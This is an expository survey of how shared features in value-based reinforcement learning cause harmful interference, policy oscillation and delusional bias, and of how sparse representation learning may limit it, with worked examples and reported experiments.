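# Representation learning as a remedy for harmful generalisation in value-based reinforcement learning

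## Value functions, features and why states get confused

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Value-based methods estimate how much future reward to expect from each situation, then pick the actions with the highest estimates. A realistic problem has too many situations for the agent to estimate each one separately, so it turns every situation into a list of numbers, called features, and computes the estimate from those. Situations with similar features get similar estimates, so experience in a few situations informs the estimates for many others. But that experience can also make other estimates worse, and the agent may act on them. Representation learning, which means training the features instead of fixing them by hand, is one proposed remedy.

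### States, values and updates

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow a given moment, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives as r₃ adds 8.1 to the return.

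The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy from then on. A state's value equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state after it, and temporal-difference (TD) learning turns that identity into a learning rule. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, it makes the change

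V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α is a small positive number, and the term in brackets is the TD error, δ. Suppose the current estimates are 2 for state A and 5 for state B, and the agent moves from A to B with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, the TD error is 3.5, and the estimate for A rises from 2 to 2.35. The target includes the learner's estimate for B, which may be wrong. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping.

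Q-learning applies the same idea to actions:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If B has two actions with estimates of 5 and 3, the target uses the 5 even when the agent then takes the other action. Q-learning is called off-policy because it evaluates the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate, using data gathered under a different policy.

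Greedification is the step that changes the policy to choose the actions with the highest estimated value. The on-policy distribution is how often the agent visits each state under its current policy. For tasks that end, Young and Sutton (2020) define it in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* as the expected fraction of all time steps that the agent spends in each state. A policy that always turns right at a junction gives every state on the left-hand path a frequency of zero. Greedification and uneven visits can cause lasting problems when states share parameters, but not when the agent stores each state's value separately, in which case Q-learning converges to the optimal values under reasonable conditions.

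### How an update at one state reaches another

In the simplest shared representation, each state s has a feature vector φ(s), and the estimate is a weighted sum of its entries, V(s) = w·φ(s). The agent adjusts only the weights w. The gradient of the estimate with respect to w is φ(s) itself, so a TD update adds αδφ(s) to the weights. For any other state s′, whether or not it follows s, the new estimate is

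(w + αδφ(s))·φ(s′) = w·φ(s′) + αδ φ(s)·φ(s′)

The estimate at s′ therefore moves in proportion to φ(s)·φ(s′), the overlap between the two feature vectors. The table below shows how the TD error of 3.5 at state A affects the estimate at a third state C, which the agent has not just visited.

| Representation | φ(A) | φ(C) | φ(A)·φ(C) | α | Change at A | Change at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, one entry per state | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | +0.35 | 0 |
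| A and C aggregated | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Overlapping features | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.05 | +0.35 | +0.175 |

The last row uses half the step size so that A's estimate changes by the same amount as before, even though A has two active features there. The overlap can also be negative, in which case C's estimate falls when A's rises.

The change at C can help or harm, depending on how C's estimate compared with its true value. If C shares A's single entry and its estimate was 2, the update raises that estimate to 2.35. This cuts the error from 2 to 1.65 without extra experience if C's true value is 4, but increases it from 1 to 1.35 if the true value is 1. Interference is the effect of an update made for one state on the predictions for others, and it can be helpful or harmful. Harmful generalisation is interference that worsens an estimate or the policy based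 on it.

When A's features overlap with B's, updating A also moves A's target, because the target includes B's estimate. Take weights (1, 1, 4), features (1, 1, 0) for A and (0, 1, 1) for B, which give the original estimates of 2 and 5. The update changes the weights to (1.175, 1.175, 4). This raises A to 2.35, but it also raises B to 5.175 without any evidence about B, which moves the target from 5.5 to about 5.66. The remaining error is 3.31, compared with 3.15 for a table. The error still shrinks in this example, but under off-policy learning the target can rise faster than the estimate, making the values diverge.

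A neural network can be described in the same way by splitting it into two parts. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes an encoder φ that turns observations into a vector and a value network that turns the vector into a value estimate. When the final layer is linear, as is common, the activations of the last hidden layer are the features and the weights of the final layer are w. Unlike in linear function approximation, training also changes the encoder, so the features change while the agent is using them.

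For the whole network, the counterpart of φ(s)·φ(s′) is the inner product of the gradients of the outputs at s and s′ with respect to all the parameters. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call this inner product "function interference". The final layer contributes exactly φ(s)·φ(s′) to it, and the encoder's parameters contribute the rest. Multiplying function interference by the derivatives of the loss at the two states shows whether an update at one state also helps at the other. This generalises the point about C above: if function interference is positive and both estimates are too low, one update improves both.

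*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that this sharing arises from the network's own inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function that its architecture and training favour, and that it can destabilise learning when one state's update has too much influence on the outputs at others. The gradient product is exact for fixed linear features, but it is only a first-order approximation of what an update does to a network. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead measures the actual change in squared TD error. This also takes less computation, because it needs only a forward pass per stored transition, while the gradient product needs a forward and a backward pass.

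### Three ways to confuse two states

Aliasing means giving two different states the same or nearly the same features, so that updating the value of one also changes the value of the other. It has more than one cause, and different causes need different fixes.

The first source of confusion is the agent's sensors. A robot may receive the same readings at two different T-junctions. Whitehead and Ballard named this perceptual aliasing in 1991, and *Learning in a State of Confusion* (Crook and Hayes, 2003) studied it in small grid worlds. One of them is a corridor where moving right is always correct. It has seven squares, numbered 0 to 6 from the left, and a goal worth 5,000 after square 6. The agent perceives only the eight squares around it, so squares 2 and 5 look identical to it, though it can tell all the others apart.

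The agent stores a single value, x, for squares 2 and 5. Square 4's best move leads to square 5, so with γ = 0.9 a method that bootstraps from the next state converges to 0.9x for square 4. From square 3, square 2 appears to be worth x and square 4 only 0.9x, so the agent turns back. Bootstrapping has spread the error to squares 3 and 4, even though the sensors identify both correctly.

Crook and Hayes also tested two versions of the agent in a larger maze of 9 by 6 squares. The version given its coordinates found the best routes within about 50,000 steps under all four learning algorithms they tried. With the eight-square view, 19 of 100 Q-learning runs still had policies after a million steps that failed to reach the goal from at least one starting square. The lost information explains little of this. The best policy available with that view needs 416 steps, summed over all starting squares,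 which is 3 per cent more than the 404 needed by an agent that knows where it is. Yet no run of one-step Q-learning found that policy. Algorithms that pass reward back over many steps at once did approach it, so the damage came from aliasing and one-step bootstrapping together.

If two states produce the same reading, no function of that reading alone can tell them apart. The agent needs a better sensor or some memory. Echchahed and Castro list the usual forms of memory: feeding the last few observations to the encoder together, or using a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

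Feature aliasing is different because the agent receives the information that distinguishes the states, but its representation discards it. A robot's sensors may give its position to the centimetre while its features record only which room it is in. Every spot in the room then shares one value estimate, and learning moves that estimate towards an average of the true values, weighted by how often the agent visits each spot. Suppose two spots are worth 0 and 10, and nine in ten visits are to the first. The shared estimate settles near 1. If a change of policy reverses the visit frequencies, the estimate settles near 9, although neither spot has changed. This dependence on the on-policy distribution can cause an agent to oscillate between policies.

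A network that is too small to distinguish states can also merge them, even when their inputs differ. In Young and Sutton's example, five states occupy separate intervals of a number line. A network with two hidden threshold units can divide the line into only three intervals, each with its own value. It can value the three states on the left-hand path exactly, or the three on the right-hand path, but in either case a state on the chosen path must share its value with one on the other. With four smoother hidden units, their agents performed well on all the reward arrangements they tried, though they learned very slowly on one.

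It is debatable how much limited network capacity matters in practice. Young and Sutton note that an Atari 2600 game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while leading agents of the time had over a million parameters, which take up more than 4,000 kilobytes. It is therefore not obvious that the standard benchmarks test the limits of a network's capacity, though Young and Sutton expect agents in richer worlds to be smaller than those worlds. They add that training never fully optimises the value estimates, so even a large network can confuse two states that it has the capacity to tell apart. More units help when capacity is too small, and more training helps when the estimates are poorly optimised, but neither helps when two states produce identical sensor readings.

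### Why generalisation has to stay

A table removes all interference because different states have no overlap, but it also gives the agent no information about states it has not visited. Forty on/off sensors have about 1.1 trillion possible readings, and an agent that encountered a thousand new ones every second would need about 35 years to encounter each one once.

Value-based networks may also generalise too little. Bengio and colleagues trained networks on data from three Atari games and measured how an update for one state changed the TD loss at states up to 30 steps before or after it in play. With fixed targets, such as values from an already trained expert network, an update tended to reduce the loss at nearby states too, especially those within ten steps. With ordinary Q-learning, this benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. They suspect that bootstrapping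 pushes the networks towards memorising individual states.

A second experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Agents uncovered a hidden picture window by window and had to classify it, and Bengio and colleagues compared low-interference networks with others on pictures outside the training set. Low interference was associated with good generalisation in ordinary classifiers, but with poor generalisation in value-based agents that had enough training data. The pattern among the agents was too weak to call a trend when all the runs were pooled. A network can therefore share too little between states that belong together while sharing too much between states that don't, and a remedy that only lowers total interference could make the first problem worse.

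Merging some states is useful. Crook and Hayes remark that controlled aliasing saves the agent from exploring distinctions that are irrelevant to the task. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, which needs to represent traffic lights but not the colour of buildings. They add that a representation with too much information slows learning, and one with too little rules out the best policy. Young and Sutton name representation learning as one way to remove harmful generalisation, but they do not specify how the learner would recognise it.

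Two states should share features when an update at one tends to move the other's estimate towards its own true value, but these true values are unknown during learning and change with the policy. For example, two corridors may have equally low values under a poor policy but very different values under a better one. A method for learning representations therefore needs an observable signal of which feature overlaps to keep and which to remove.

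## How shared features lead to oscillation and bad policies

Young and Sutton built three problems, each with five states and one decision, that show how shared features can prevent an agent from learning a good policy. In all three, the features let the agent value every state on its current path exactly. Even so, the agent either switches between the two available policies forever or can settle on the worse one.

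### Evaluation and greedification

Their analysis starts with approximate policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The evaluation step takes the current policy and finds the parameters that minimise

Σ μ(s)[v̂(s) − v(s)]²

where v(s) is the true value of state s under that policy, v̂(s) is the estimate, and μ(s) is the on-policy distribution. The greedification step looks one move ahead from each state. It adds the reward for each action to the estimated value of the state that follows, then changes the policy to the action with the highest total. A fixed point is a set of estimates that both steps leave unchanged.

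Unlike a real agent, the algorithm is given the environment's dynamics and fits its estimates to the true values, so bootstrapping, noise and a shortage of data can't explain its failures. The failures come from weighting the error by μ(s). A state that the current policy never reaches has μ(s) = 0, so it adds nothing to the error, and its estimate is whatever the shared features happen to produce. Greedification still uses that estimate, because it evaluates an action partly by the estimated value of the next state.

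### One decision, three arrangements of rewards

The agent starts in state A and goes left or right, and this is the only choice that has any effect. Left leads through B and D to the end of the episode, and right leads through C and E. The move out of A gives no reward, and there is no discounting. A has its own feature, B and E share one, and C and D share another. Each shared feature has one weight, which is the value estimate for both of its states.

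The rewards are +1 and −1 on the left path and +3 and −1 on the right path. B therefore always has value 0 and C has value 2, so the agent should go right. The examples differ only in the order of the rewards along each path, which changes the values of D and E.

| Example | Value of D | Value of E | Estimates of B and C after going left | Estimates of B and C after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
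| Oscillating | 1 | 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | The policy switches every time |
| Two fixed points | −1 | −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Either policy persists |
| Worst case | −1 | 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | The agent always ends up going left |

In the oscillating example, an agent that goes left learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth 1. C takes its estimate from D, so going right looks better. Once the agent goes right, it learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. B takes its estimate from E, so going left looks better again, and the cycle repeats forever.

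When there are two fixed points, each policy looks better than the other under its own estimates, and the starting policy determines which one the agent ends up with. If the agent initially goes right with a probability of a quarter or less, it ends up going left permanently.

### The worst case in full

In the worst-case example, the left path gives a reward of +1 between B and D and −1 at the end. The right path gives −1 between C and E and +3 at the end.

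Suppose the agent starts by going right. It visits C and E, so evaluation sets the weight for C and D to 2 and the weight for B and E to 3. These estimates are exact for C and E. But B shares E's weight, so at A, going left now looks worth 3 and going right looks worth 2, and the agent switches to going left.

The agent now visits B and D. Evaluation changes the weight for B and E to 0 and the weight for C and D to −1, so the value estimates are again exact for the visited states. The agent correctly values going left at 0 but values going right at −1, when it is really worth 2, so it stays on the left. More evaluation can't help, because the error it minimises is already zero.

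A mixed policy does no better. If the agent goes right with probability ρ, each shared weight becomes an average over visits:

v̂(B) = 3ρ + 0(1 − ρ) = 3ρ

v̂(C) = 2ρ − (1 − ρ) = 3ρ − 1

The estimated value of going left is exactly 1 higher than that of going right, whatever the value of ρ. An agent that goes left but tries the right path in 2.5 per cent of episodes would estimate B at 0.075 and C at −0.925. It learns from its visits to C, but it visits D 39 times as often, and C and D share a weight.

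Subtracting one average from the other gives a formula that covers all three examples:

v̂(B) − v̂(C) = (1 − ρ)[v(B) − v(D)] + ρ[v(E) − v(C)]

The first bracket is the reward for moving from B to D, and the second is minus the reward for moving from C to E. The final reward on each path cancels out. Adding a million to the reward for leaving E would make the right path worth 1,000,002, but the agent would still prefer the left path by 1. The loss therefore has no upper limit, even though these features can represent both the better policy and the exact value of every state on its path.

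### The same failures in learning agents

Practical methods usually bootstrap, learn from samples and change their policies gradually. Young and Sutton proved that bootstrapping does not remove the problem. Approximate value iteration fits its estimates to the Bellman backup of its previous estimates instead of to true values. It has the same fixed points as approximate policy iteration if the features are linear and, for each deterministic policy, exactly one setting of the weights gives zero error on the states visited. All three examples meet these conditions. Aliasing and greedification are enough to cause the problem in these examples, unlike in Crook and Hayes's maze.

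They then ran each of three learning algorithms 30 times on each example. One was Q-learning with 5 per cent random actions. The other two were actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic) that evaluates the policy's actions. One critic learned from complete returns and the other by TD learning.

On the worst-case example, all three algorithms consistently converged to the left policy. Q-learning initially moved towards the better policy, but its policy suddenly got worse because its estimates for the visited states became more accurate.

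On the oscillating example, Q-learning kept switching, while both actor-critics settled on a mixture of left and right in which B and C had roughly equal estimates. The averages are 3ρ for B and 1 + ρ for C, and both equal 1.5 when the agent goes right half the time. Its expected return is then 1, half what it could earn, so gradual policy changes stopped the oscillation but did not recover the lost reward. On the example with two fixed points, some runs reached one policy and some the other, though a few runs of the TD actor-critic seemed to reach neither.

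The last experiments used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns by Q-learning from stored transitions. No two states had the same input, so any aliasing had to come from the network itself. The agents with four hidden units performed well throughout, but those with two had less uniform results:

- On the oscillating example, the estimates for left and right converged to nearly the same value, and the agents kept switching policy and lost reward.
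- On the example with two fixed points, many runs first approached the worse policy, but all 30 eventually found the better one.
- On the worst-case example, 23 of the 30 runs settled on the worse policy. The other seven escaped it only to oscillate, with similar estimates for both actions.

Young and Sutton could not tell whether the recoveries in the example with two fixed points reflect a general property of DQN or a quirk of their set-up. They also compared network sizes using a single step size throughout, the one that worked best for the four-unit network on the worst-case example, so part of the smaller network's trouble may come from an unsuitable step size.

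### Why Monte Carlo policy gradient is spared

Monte Carlo policy gradient, or REINFORCE, adjusts the policy without estimating the value of B or C. It runs an episode, records the return, and changes the probabilities of the actions it took according to that return. In all three examples the right path returns 2 and the left path returns 0, so the expected return is 2ρ, which rises with ρ whatever features B, C, D and E share.

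On average, a policy-gradient agent's updates follow the gradient of one fixed objective, the expected return. The best policy that the agent can represent maximises this objective, so it is always a fixed point, and with a suitably shrinking step size the agent can't cycle. Evaluation and greedification share no such objective, because evaluation minimises an error whose weights change whenever greedification changes the policy.

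Policy gradient can stop at a local optimum, and its updates vary a lot from one episode to the next, which is the main reason for using value functions. It can also be slow when the current policy rarely visits the states that matter. For example, if ρ is a logistic function of a single parameter, the gradient of the expected return is 2ρ(1 − ρ), which is 0.5 when ρ is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when ρ is 0.01. Some methods with an explicit policy also lack policy gradient's protection. Both actor-critics evaluated actions using the estimates of B and C, and both failed on the worst-case example.

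### Stable weights and unstable policies

Gordon found in 1996, long before these examples, that SARSA(0) can oscillate between policies. SARSA(0) is a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000), Gordon proved that SARSA(0)'s weights cannot diverge with linear features and a policy that changes only between episodes.

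The proof relies on the number of greedy policies being finite. During any one episode, SARSA(0) moves the weights towards the fixed point for evaluating the current policy. The fixed point changes with the policy, but finitely many policies have finitely many fixed points, which all lie within some bounded region, so the weights eventually enter a bounded region and stay there. Gordon warned that his bound is too loose to give much reason to expect useful value estimates. In *On the Chattering of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Laroche and Tachet des Combes later derived how fast a version of SARSA reaches such a region, and showed that the region can be much smaller when rewards are not too large.

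In *Approximate value iteration with randomized policies*, De Farias and Van Roy (2000) showed that approximate value iteration may have no fixed point, and that a class of randomised policies guarantees at least one. The half-and-half mixture in the oscillating example is a fixed point of this kind. But a fixed point can still give a bad policy, as the only fixed point in the worst-case example does.

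Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, explain geometrically where the weights end up. They divide the space of possible weights into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the average update points towards a "landmark", the weights to which evaluation of that region's policy would converge. The landmark changes abruptly when the weights cross into another region.

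The five-state examples match this description. The agent goes left when the weight for B and E is larger than the weight for C and D, and right when it is smaller. If we plot one weight against the other, the line where they are equal separates the "left" region from the "right" region.

- In the worst-case example, the landmark for left is (0, −1) and the landmark for right is (3, 2). Both lie in the left region, so every path ends there.
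- In the example with two fixed points, the landmarks are (0, −1) and (−1, 2). Each lies in its own region and holds any weights that get close enough.
- In the oscillating example, the landmarks are (0, 1) and (3, 2), and each lies across the line from the region it governs. The updates push the weights onto the line from both sides, then along it to (1.5, 1.5), where the pushes cancel.

Gopalan and Thoppe call this last outcome a sliding mode. If the step size shrinks over time, the weights can converge while the greedy policy keeps switching.

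### Delusional bias

Shared features can also make an agent pursue a value that no policy it can represent would achieve. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier named this problem delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018). The Q-learning target uses the action with the highest estimated value at each next state separately, but the features may not allow a single greedy policy to choose all of those actions.

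The main illustration has four states in a row, s₁ to s₄, with no discounting. Action a₂ moves the agent to the next state, and at s₄ it ends the episode with a reward of 2. Action a₁ ends the episode with no reward, except at s₁, where it gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10 per cent chance of moving the agent to s₄ instead of ending the episode. The best policy is to take a₂ in every state, which gives a total reward of 2.

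The agent has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, which produce these estimates:

| State | Estimate for a₁ | Estimate for a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | θ₂ | 0.8θ₁ |
| s₂ | 0 | 0.8θ₁ |
| s₃ | 0 | −θ₁ |
| s₄ | θ₂ | −θ₁ |

The agent needs a positive θ₁ to choose a₂ at s₂ but a negative θ₁ to choose a₂ at s₃, so it cannot represent the best plan. The best policy it can represent takes a₁ at s₁, and a₂ if it reaches s₄. This policy earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average, and the weights (−2, 0.5) represent it.

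Q-learning also fails to find this policy. When the agent acts at random half the time, Q-learning converges to about (−0.235, 0.279). At s₄ the estimate for a₂ is 0.235, below the 0.279 for a₁, so the agent gives up the reward of 2 and earns only 0.3.

The updates at s₂ help explain why. The target for a₂ at s₂ is the highest estimate at s₃, which is 0.235, while the current estimate is 0.8 × (−0.235) = −0.188. The update therefore raises θ₁, which lowers the estimate for a₂ at both s₃ and s₄. Fitting a value that assumes a₂ at both s₂ and s₃ thus spoils the estimate that the agent needs at s₄. When Lu and colleagues left out the updates that combine incompatible choices, Q-learning converged to the best policy that the features allow.

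Lu and colleagues also tested small grid worlds with random features, using four features for a 4-by-4 grid and five for a 5-by-5 grid. Approximate value iteration and Q-learning produced policies worth nothing in 9 of 10 trials on the smaller grid and in all 10 on the larger one. A method that tracks which action choices each value depends on came close to the best possible score with the same features. However, random features are a harsh test because they give the agent no useful similarity between neighbouring squares. Lu and colleagues left open how common delusional bias is in practice.

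Any approximator of finite capacity rules out some combination of choices, and this has been given as a reason why a more expressive network does not resolve the problem. But a ruled-out combination does no harm if the agent never needs it, so better features could still help by making the useful combinations possible.

Young and Sutton regard delusional bias as closely related to their own examples, but the two differ in what the features can express. In the five-state problems, only the choice at A matters, and the features can express both options. The worst-case agent can represent the best policy but still abandons it, even without bootstrapping. Features that can express every useful policy would therefore not be a complete remedy.

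### Repairing the worst case by hand

Young and Sutton suggest "better representation learning methods which remove the kind of bad generalization" behind these failures, but they did not test the idea. They also suggest algorithms that take more account of how the value function and the policy affect each other, which would change the learning rule rather than the features.

A theorem in Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* gives some support to the proposal. It covers continuing, discounted tasks in which each group of states shares one estimate. Suppose approximate value iteration, with errors weighted by the on-policy distribution, reaches a fixed point whose policy visits every group. The average loss per step is then at most 2γ times the smallest error any set of group estimates could achieve against the optimal values. Grouping states with similar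 optimal values therefore limits this loss. The worst-case example instead pools values of 0 with 3 and 2 with −1, so even the best shared estimates are wrong by 1.5.

The theorem also complicates the case against the on-policy distribution. With weights fixed in advance, the factor in the corresponding bound is 4γ/(1 − γ), which is 396 at γ = 0.99, compared with 1.98 for on-policy weights. Van Roy showed that equal weights can produce losses as large as the weaker bound allows. On-policy weighting can thus limit losses better when a fixed point exists and the states are grouped well, although it also allows the failures in the five-state examples. Whether the result extends beyond grouped states to linear features in general remained open.

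The worst-case example is small enough to test different representations on. In the table below, we assume that a state's estimate changes only when the agent visits that state or another state that shares its weight. A has its own feature in every representation.

| Representation | Estimates of B and C after going left | Estimates of B and C after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sharing | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always left |
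| B and E separated | 0 and −1 | Last value of B, and 2 | Left persists; right can also persist |
| C and D separated | 0 and last value of C | 3 and 2 | Oscillation once the agent has visited C |
| All states separated | 0 and last value of C | Last value of B, and 2 | Depends on the starting estimates |
| One feature equal to the true value | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | Right |

Separating B from E removes the error that made the agent leave the right path. But an agent already on the left path still estimates C at −1, because C shares a weight with D, so it stays on the left. The problem now has two fixed points instead of a single bad one.

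Separating only C from D removes one harmful overlap but makes the agent oscillate, which it did not do with the original features. Once the agent has learned that C is worth 2, it goes right. This raises the shared estimate for B and E to 3, so the agent goes left. There it learns that B is worth 0, and because it still values C at 2, it goes right again.

Separating every state amounts to using a table, so visits to B and D provide no information about C. If C's estimate starts at −1, an agent that doesn't explore will always go left. If the estimate starts at 5, the agent goes right, learns the true value of 2 and keeps going right. Exploration would also solve this problem, but only because the environment is so small. An agent that goes right in one episode out of 40 would soon learn C's value.

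If the shared features are replaced with a single feature f, equal to each state's true value (0 for B, 2 for C, −1 for D and 3 for E), the estimate becomes wf(s), with one weight w to learn. An agent that goes left learns only from B and D. B fits any w because its feature is 0, but D requires −w = −1, so w = 1. The estimate for C is then 2, although the agent has never been there. The agent switches to the right, where C and E also give w = 1, so it stays there.

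This repair still generalises a great deal, since an update at D changes the estimates for C and E. The change helps because the features are in the right proportions. But the feature's designer already knew the values that the agent was supposed to learn. The repair also depends on D having a nonzero value. If both states on the left path were worth 0, every w would fit the data, and C's estimate would again depend on the initial w.

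Including the optimal Q function among several features does not guarantee that learning finds the best policy. Gopalan and Thoppe tested a linear version of DQN on a problem with two states and two actions, using two features, one of which was the optimal Q function. Three runs started from the same weights, which gave a policy close to the best one. One run converged to the best policy, another converged to a worse policy, and the third oscillated between two poor policies. If the optimal Q function were the only feature, any positive weight would give the best policy. The second feature lets the weights express other policies, and some of those policies have landmarks in their own regions or form a sliding mode with a neighbour.

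To solve the worst-case example, representation learning would therefore have to separate C from D, so that learning about one does not determine the estimate of the other. It would also have to use experience on the left path to estimate C correctly while the agent's policy still avoids it.

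## Sparse and local features that limit interference

The most direct way to keep an update at D from changing the estimate for C is to give the two states no active features in common. A sparse representation, which has many features but only a few that are nonzero in any one state, does this for most pairs of states. A feature that is zero in either of two states adds nothing to their overlap φ(s)·φ(s′), so if the states share few active features, an update to one barely changes the estimate for the other. When the agent later bootstraps from the second state, it still uses the estimate it learned there.

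Interference also depends on which states share features. A representation is local if only nearby states share features. Sparse features are often local, because similar inputs tend to activate the same units, but sparsity doesn't guarantee locality.

### Tile coding

Tile coding is a hand-built sparse representation that long predates deep reinforcement learning. It covers the state space with several grids, slightly offset from one another. Each cell, or tile, is a feature that equals 1 when the state falls inside it and 0 otherwise, so each state activates one tile per grid.

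Four grids can cover positions between 0 and 10 with tiles 4 units wide, each grid shifted by 1 from the last. Every whole number is a boundary in exactly one grid. Position 4.5 shares three of its four active tiles with 5.5, two with 6.5, one with 7.5 and none with 8.5. With a step size of α = 0.025, a TD error of 3.5 at 4.5 raises the estimate there by 0.35. The estimates at the other four positions rise by about 0.26, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.

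An update at position 4.5 still shifts its own target a little, because the next state is usually a neighbour, but tile coding protects targets in the rest of the space. The remaining interference is often useful, since neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. It does harm when a wall separates two positions that are close on the map.

The number of tiles, like the number of entries in a table, grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so an agent that learns from images needs another way to get sparse features. The obvious option is to train a network to produce them.

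### A penalty that makes a network sparse

Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 and 256 units. The second layer's 256 activations are the features. The units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

To make the features sparse, they added a penalty called a distributional regulariser to the training loss. It treats each unit's activations over many states as a probability distribution and compares that with a target distribution that has most of its mass near zero. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For exponential distributions, with a target mean of β and an average activation of β̂, it equals

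log(β̂/β) + β/β̂ − 1

This penalty is zero when β̂ = β and positive on either side, so it also penalises units that are less active than the target. Suppose the target mean is 0.1. A unit with an average activation of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.81, while a unit with an average of 0.02 has a penalty of 2.39. We want the less active unit, but its penalty is almost three times as large, and training pushes its activity back up.

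Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the single target with the set of all exponential distributions whose mean is at most β. They proved that the divergence from the nearest member of this set is the formula above when β̂ exceeds β and zero otherwise, so this clipped penalty puts no pressure on quiet units. In their tests, the unclipped penalty made the features denser than an ordinary network's in several problems, whereas the clipped version always made them sparser.

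Even the clipped penalty constrains only a unit's average activation, not the number of states that activate it, so a unit that responds very weakly in every state would also satisfy it. ReLUs help because they can output exactly zero over a whole region of the input space. Sigmoid units never reach zero, and when Liu and colleagues used them, every unit stayed active in every state.

### Frozen features under Sarsa(0)

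In their main experiment, they first trained each network to reduce the squared TD error on a batch of data from a fixed policy that explored much of the state space. They then froze the encoder, and a Sarsa(0) agent learned a policy by adjusting only the final layer's weights. For every kind of network, they searched a wide range of settings and kept those that gave the best control performance.

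The experiments used four standard problems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, and in Puddle World, the agent crosses a square while avoiding puddles. Acrobot is a two-link pendulum that must swing its tip upwards, and in Catcher, a paddle catches falling objects.

Liu and colleagues also measured activation overlap, which French introduced in 1991. Their version counts the units active in both of two states. The table gives the average count, out of 256 units, over all pairs of five widely spaced states in Puddle World, next to the control results in all four problems. Dropout switches off random units during training, and the two weight penalties discourage large weights.

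| How the network was trained | Overlap in Puddle World | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped sparsity penalty | 8.8 | Matched tile coding in all four problems |
| Dropout | 31.2 | Good in Puddle World, poor in the others |
| No regularisation | 54.0 | Poor in all four; learned nothing in Catcher |
| Penalty on squared weights | 111.5 | Good early in Mountain Car, failed in the others |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 142.5 | Good early in Mountain Car, failed in the others |

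Weight penalties and dropout served as controls for whether any form of regularisation would have done as well, and none of them did. The weight penalties at least doubled the overlap, because a network with small weights can still have most of its units active.

The estimates for the five states show the link between overlap and bootstrapping more directly. With the sparsity penalty or dropout, the estimates stayed in a steady order and converged near their true values. With the other networks, they were badly wrong and tended to fall together, possibly because a drop in one part of the space lowered the estimates elsewhere.

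Liu and colleagues froze the encoder to separate the quality of the features from the difficulty of training a network step by step. This design leaves open whether a network would stay sparse while its targets and policy keep changing. It also removes all interference through the encoder's parameters. The batch came from a policy that covered the state space, so the features reflect states that an agent might never have visited under its own policy.

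### Sparsity while the encoder is learning

Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Learning Sparse Representations Incrementally in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the features and values together in DQN agents on Mountain Car and Catcher, with 500 runs per method. Many units were dead, outputting zero in every state. A network with few live units has low activation overlap because few of its units can be active, so Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton also divided the overlap by the number of live units.

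In Mountain Car, the agent lost one point on every step except those that reached the goal, so its total reward over 200,000 steps gives the number of times it reached the goal.

| Method | Overlap | Live units | Overlap as a share of live units | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 17.9 | 29 | 0.64 | 1,115 |
| Clipped sparsity penalty | 13.3 | 21 | 0.65 | 1,131 |
| Penalty on squared activations | 4.5 | 22 | 0.22 | 1,401 |
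| Penalty on squared weights | 39.5 | 117 | 0.34 | 1,367 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 93.7 | 208 | 0.45 | 1,406 |

Two typical states in plain DQN share almost two thirds of the network's live units, although raw overlap makes it look sparser than either network with a weight penalty. The Puddle World figures are also raw counts, but Liu and colleagues separately measured the percentage of active units, excluding dead ones, and again found their network to be sparse.

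The clipped penalty, which worked well on frozen features, made no clear difference to sparsity here. Only the penalty on squared activations gave sparser features than plain DQN in both problems. The sparsest features did not always give the best performance. In Catcher, a penalty on absolute activations gave the lowest share, 0.15, but left only 38 live units. The agent scored 10,666 points, compared with 11,658 for plain DQN. The penalty on squared activations gave the best score in Catcher, 11,875, with a share of 0.30. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton suspect that an agent needs both sparse features and many live units, but they left that for later work.

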